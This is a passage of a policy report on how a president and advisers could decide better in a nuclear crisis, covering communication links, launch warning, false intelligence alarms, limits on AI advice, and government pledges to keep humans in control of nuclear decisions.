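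A good script doesn't help if the call drops. On 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush had trouble reaching senior officials from his aircraft, and his line to Vice President Dick Cheney kept cutting out. A second link would help most if it used different equipment. If two links each failed 20% of the time and their failures were independent, both would fail together 4% of the time. Two links that relied on the same satellite could fail together far more often.

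Chambers and colleagues suggest using commercial systems where possible. Links that must work after a nuclear explosion would need expensive special equipment.

### Warning before a launch

Better sensors would add little warning time against ballistic missiles, since detecting a launch instantly would save only the minute or so that satellites now take. New satellites that track missiles after their engines burn out might supply evidence before ground radars could. But if they relied on infrared, as current satellites do, they would not provide the independent check that radar does. Better sensors would help more against cruise missiles and gliders, where a few extra minutes might let a president escape an attack on Washington.

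Advisers could meet hours or days before a launch if they had intelligence about an enemy's preparations. Analysts might see mobile launchers leaving their bases or intercept an unusual order. They have to know the routine to recognise something unusual, but Chambers and colleagues say the United States watches nuclear forces less closely than it did in the Cold War. They also want the warnings to reach senior officials outside the Pentagon.

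Most such warnings would probably be false, because real preparations for a nuclear attack are so rare. Suppose an enemy is preparing to strike in one tense week out of 100, and analysts see suspicious activity in 90% of the weeks with preparations and 5% of the weeks without them. Only about 15% of the warnings would be correct.

Chambers and colleagues consider this tolerable because a false warning would start a discussion rather than a strike. But the discussion also carries risks. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to watch for signs of a coming attack, including lights on late in government buildings. An emergency meeting in Washington could have looked like one of those signs.

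False warnings can also make leaders slow to believe a true one. Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 against an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October its military intelligence chief thought war unlikely until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

The greatest danger comes if officers count early intelligence a second time when missiles seem to be in flight, which NORAD's rules would allow, according to Blair. A mistaken warning on Monday and a faulty satellite reading on Wednesday could then seem to confirm a launch. Officials could reduce this risk by using early intelligence to call a meeting but never to confirm a launch.

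### AI before and during a crisis

Staff could use AI to test the handbook long before anyone needs it, for example by asking a model how Russia could misread each planned step or what would make a response fail. Experts would then have weeks to check the answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, as long as people keep the critical decisions. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that there have been too few nuclear crises to supply much training data. The model's answers are therefore more useful as possibilities to investigate than as forecasts.

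During a crisis, AI could help sort and display evidence. Chambers and colleagues observe that a president with little time would probably hear the situation described by voice or video link, without anything like the computer models officials use for hurricanes. The Pentagon approved requirements for a display tool in early 2018 and put the Air Force in charge of developing it. The tool would need accurate data and would have to work wherever the president was.

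A clear display can still be wrong, because the last image may stay on the screen after a link fails, and two symbols may come from the same sensor. In November 1979 several command centres displayed the same simulated attack. Each important item should therefore show its source, its age and whether data from an independent sensor match it. A president could check one or two of those items in a few minutes by asking the officers who watch the sensors.

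A recommendation takes seconds to read but much longer to check, because it rests on both the evidence and a guess about how the enemy will react. The shortest complete consultation described earlier took 17 minutes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that neglect more creative options.

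| Use of AI | Time to check it | What a leader could check in a few minutes | Mistake he would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing assumptions before a crisis | Weeks | Whether a key assumption is still true | An old error that everyone has accepted |
| Displaying evidence | Minutes for a few items | The source and age of one or two reports | A report that never reached the screen |
| Recommending an action | Hours | Whether a human adviser disagrees, and whether waiting is an option | A false premise, or a better option the model left out |

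These differences support a rule, which is this report's own analysis and not a published proposal. When a leader has only minutes, AI may display evidence with its sources but may not recommend an action. It may recommend one only when staff have time to trace the claims behind the recommendation. The government would need to adopt the rule in peacetime, because nobody could debate it with missiles in flight. The rule might deprive a leader of a good suggestion, but there is no public evidence that AI advice improves such decisions.

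### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. This was a political statement with no means of enforcement. Trump and Xi reportedly reached a broader understanding in November 2026, but it is not in writing.

American policy covers more of the process. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Su and colleagues quote, promises human involvement in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It remains the latest formal review, though a president could change the policy. The defence act for 2025 also makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A 2023 bill would have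 barred spending on nuclear launches by autonomous weapons, but it lapsed.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution is not binding. Some of these governments may still accept the principle, since Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

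Su and colleagues report that some states without nuclear weapons have the opposite objection, that a pledge of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States therefore dropped the pledge from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* still describes the declaration as covering nuclear decisions, which seems to fit the earlier version. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration but appears to pay it little attention.

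Russia later told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the United Nations that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Pledge | Does it cover the advice a leader receives? | Does it cover the decision or order? | Status |
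|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Yes, through the word "informing" | Yes | A president can change it |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | Yes, when forces carry it out | A statement of policy in law |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | Political statement |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Partly, through the systems that carry it | Yes | Not binding |
| Indian statement, 2026 | No | Yes | Political statement |

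### Who controls the advice?

A leader can keep full control of the final order and still act on a false report. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that preventing AI from taking over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects to the argument that AI is mere "decision support" because a human remains responsible.

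The Arms Control Association explains that humans in the loop used to verify information and deal with technical faults, as Petrov did in 1983, as well as approve orders. If software did the verifying and a president only approved the result, a government could still claim that a human was in the loop.

AI Frontiers takes a calmer view, arguing that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders in particular will not give up power over those decisions. That may be true of the decision itself, but intelligence that AI has processed for a conventional war could still reach the president in a nuclear briefing, because conventional and nuclear forces share most of the command network.

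### From principle to practice

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* likewise calls for practical safeguards to follow appeals by Nobel laureates and other public figures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, has the most detailed list of measures. It recommends narrow, written limits on what decision-support tools may do, and records that show who was accountable for each step. It also advises designers to avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation. A tool introduced for maintenance or sorting images would need new tests and approval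 before anyone used it for more sensitive decisions.

Su and colleagues want regular reviews, stricter national standards for high-risk systems and possibly a way to shut a system down. Being able to shut it down would be useful only if staff could still do the work themselves, so exercises should include turning the AI off.

Chambers and colleagues' advice on early intelligence would also suit AI. They want analysts to state their confidence and the reliability of their sources, and missile warnings to rest on several independent sources. Answers that a model gives with 80% confidence should be right about eight times in ten. There are too few real crises to confirm this for nuclear decisions, so a leader should treat the number with caution and ask which facts support it.

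The Federation of American Scientists calls for tests for false alarms, hostile manipulation and changes in a model's performance over time. It also calls for testing the people and the AI together in realistic conditions, which would take far longer than testing software alone. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. A computer could run that many simulated cases in a day, but cabinet members who met for one exercise a year could not complete 100. Even if they did 100 without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 3% at the same level of confidence.

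Testing may also show that a model is unfit for the job. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes a judgment that language models remain "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions.

Another idea from the February meeting was that AI companies could refuse to let customers use their models for launch decisions, but a refusal might not be enough to prevent it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons.

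### What preparation gains and costs

These measures leave the forces as they are, so they do little to weaken deterrence. They might even strengthen it, because an attacker in a regional war may be counting on confusion in Washington. The handbook would have to be kept secret, since an enemy who obtained it could learn which responses the president had ruled out.

The main weakness is that the people who matter most have the least time to rehearse. A president can order his staff to write a handbook and then never open it. His advisers are more likely to attend exercises if he attends them himself.

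Smoother procedures could also make it easier to launch in haste. A participant in the February meeting argued that responding slowly to a nuclear crisis can help calm it. Chambers and colleagues want procedures that help a president decide in time, but without them a confused president might wait, which would be the right choice in a false alarm. The briefing should therefore include waiting as an option and list the forces that would survive an attack. Some exercises should also turn out to be false alarms, because officials who always rehearse a real attack may learn to expect one.

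| | Time gained | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handbook | Perhaps hours of staff work | A regional war or another slow crisis | Staff time; old assumptions; harm if it leaks |
| Annual exercises | No later deadline, but more minutes for questions | Any nuclear crisis | Leaders' time; embarrassing leaks |
| Plainer briefings | Perhaps a minute or two of useful time | A reported missile attack | A hasty launch may become easier |
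| Reliable links | The minutes otherwise lost to failed calls | Any crisis with scattered advisers | Money, especially for links that survive an attack |
| Earlier intelligence warning | Hours or days | An attack with visible preparations | Many false warnings; analysts taken from other work |
| Better missile sensors | Seconds or minutes | A missile attack, especially on the leadership | High cost for little time |
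| No AI recommendations in the last minutes | None, but no minutes spent on advice nobody can check | A reported missile attack | A useful suggestion may go unheard |
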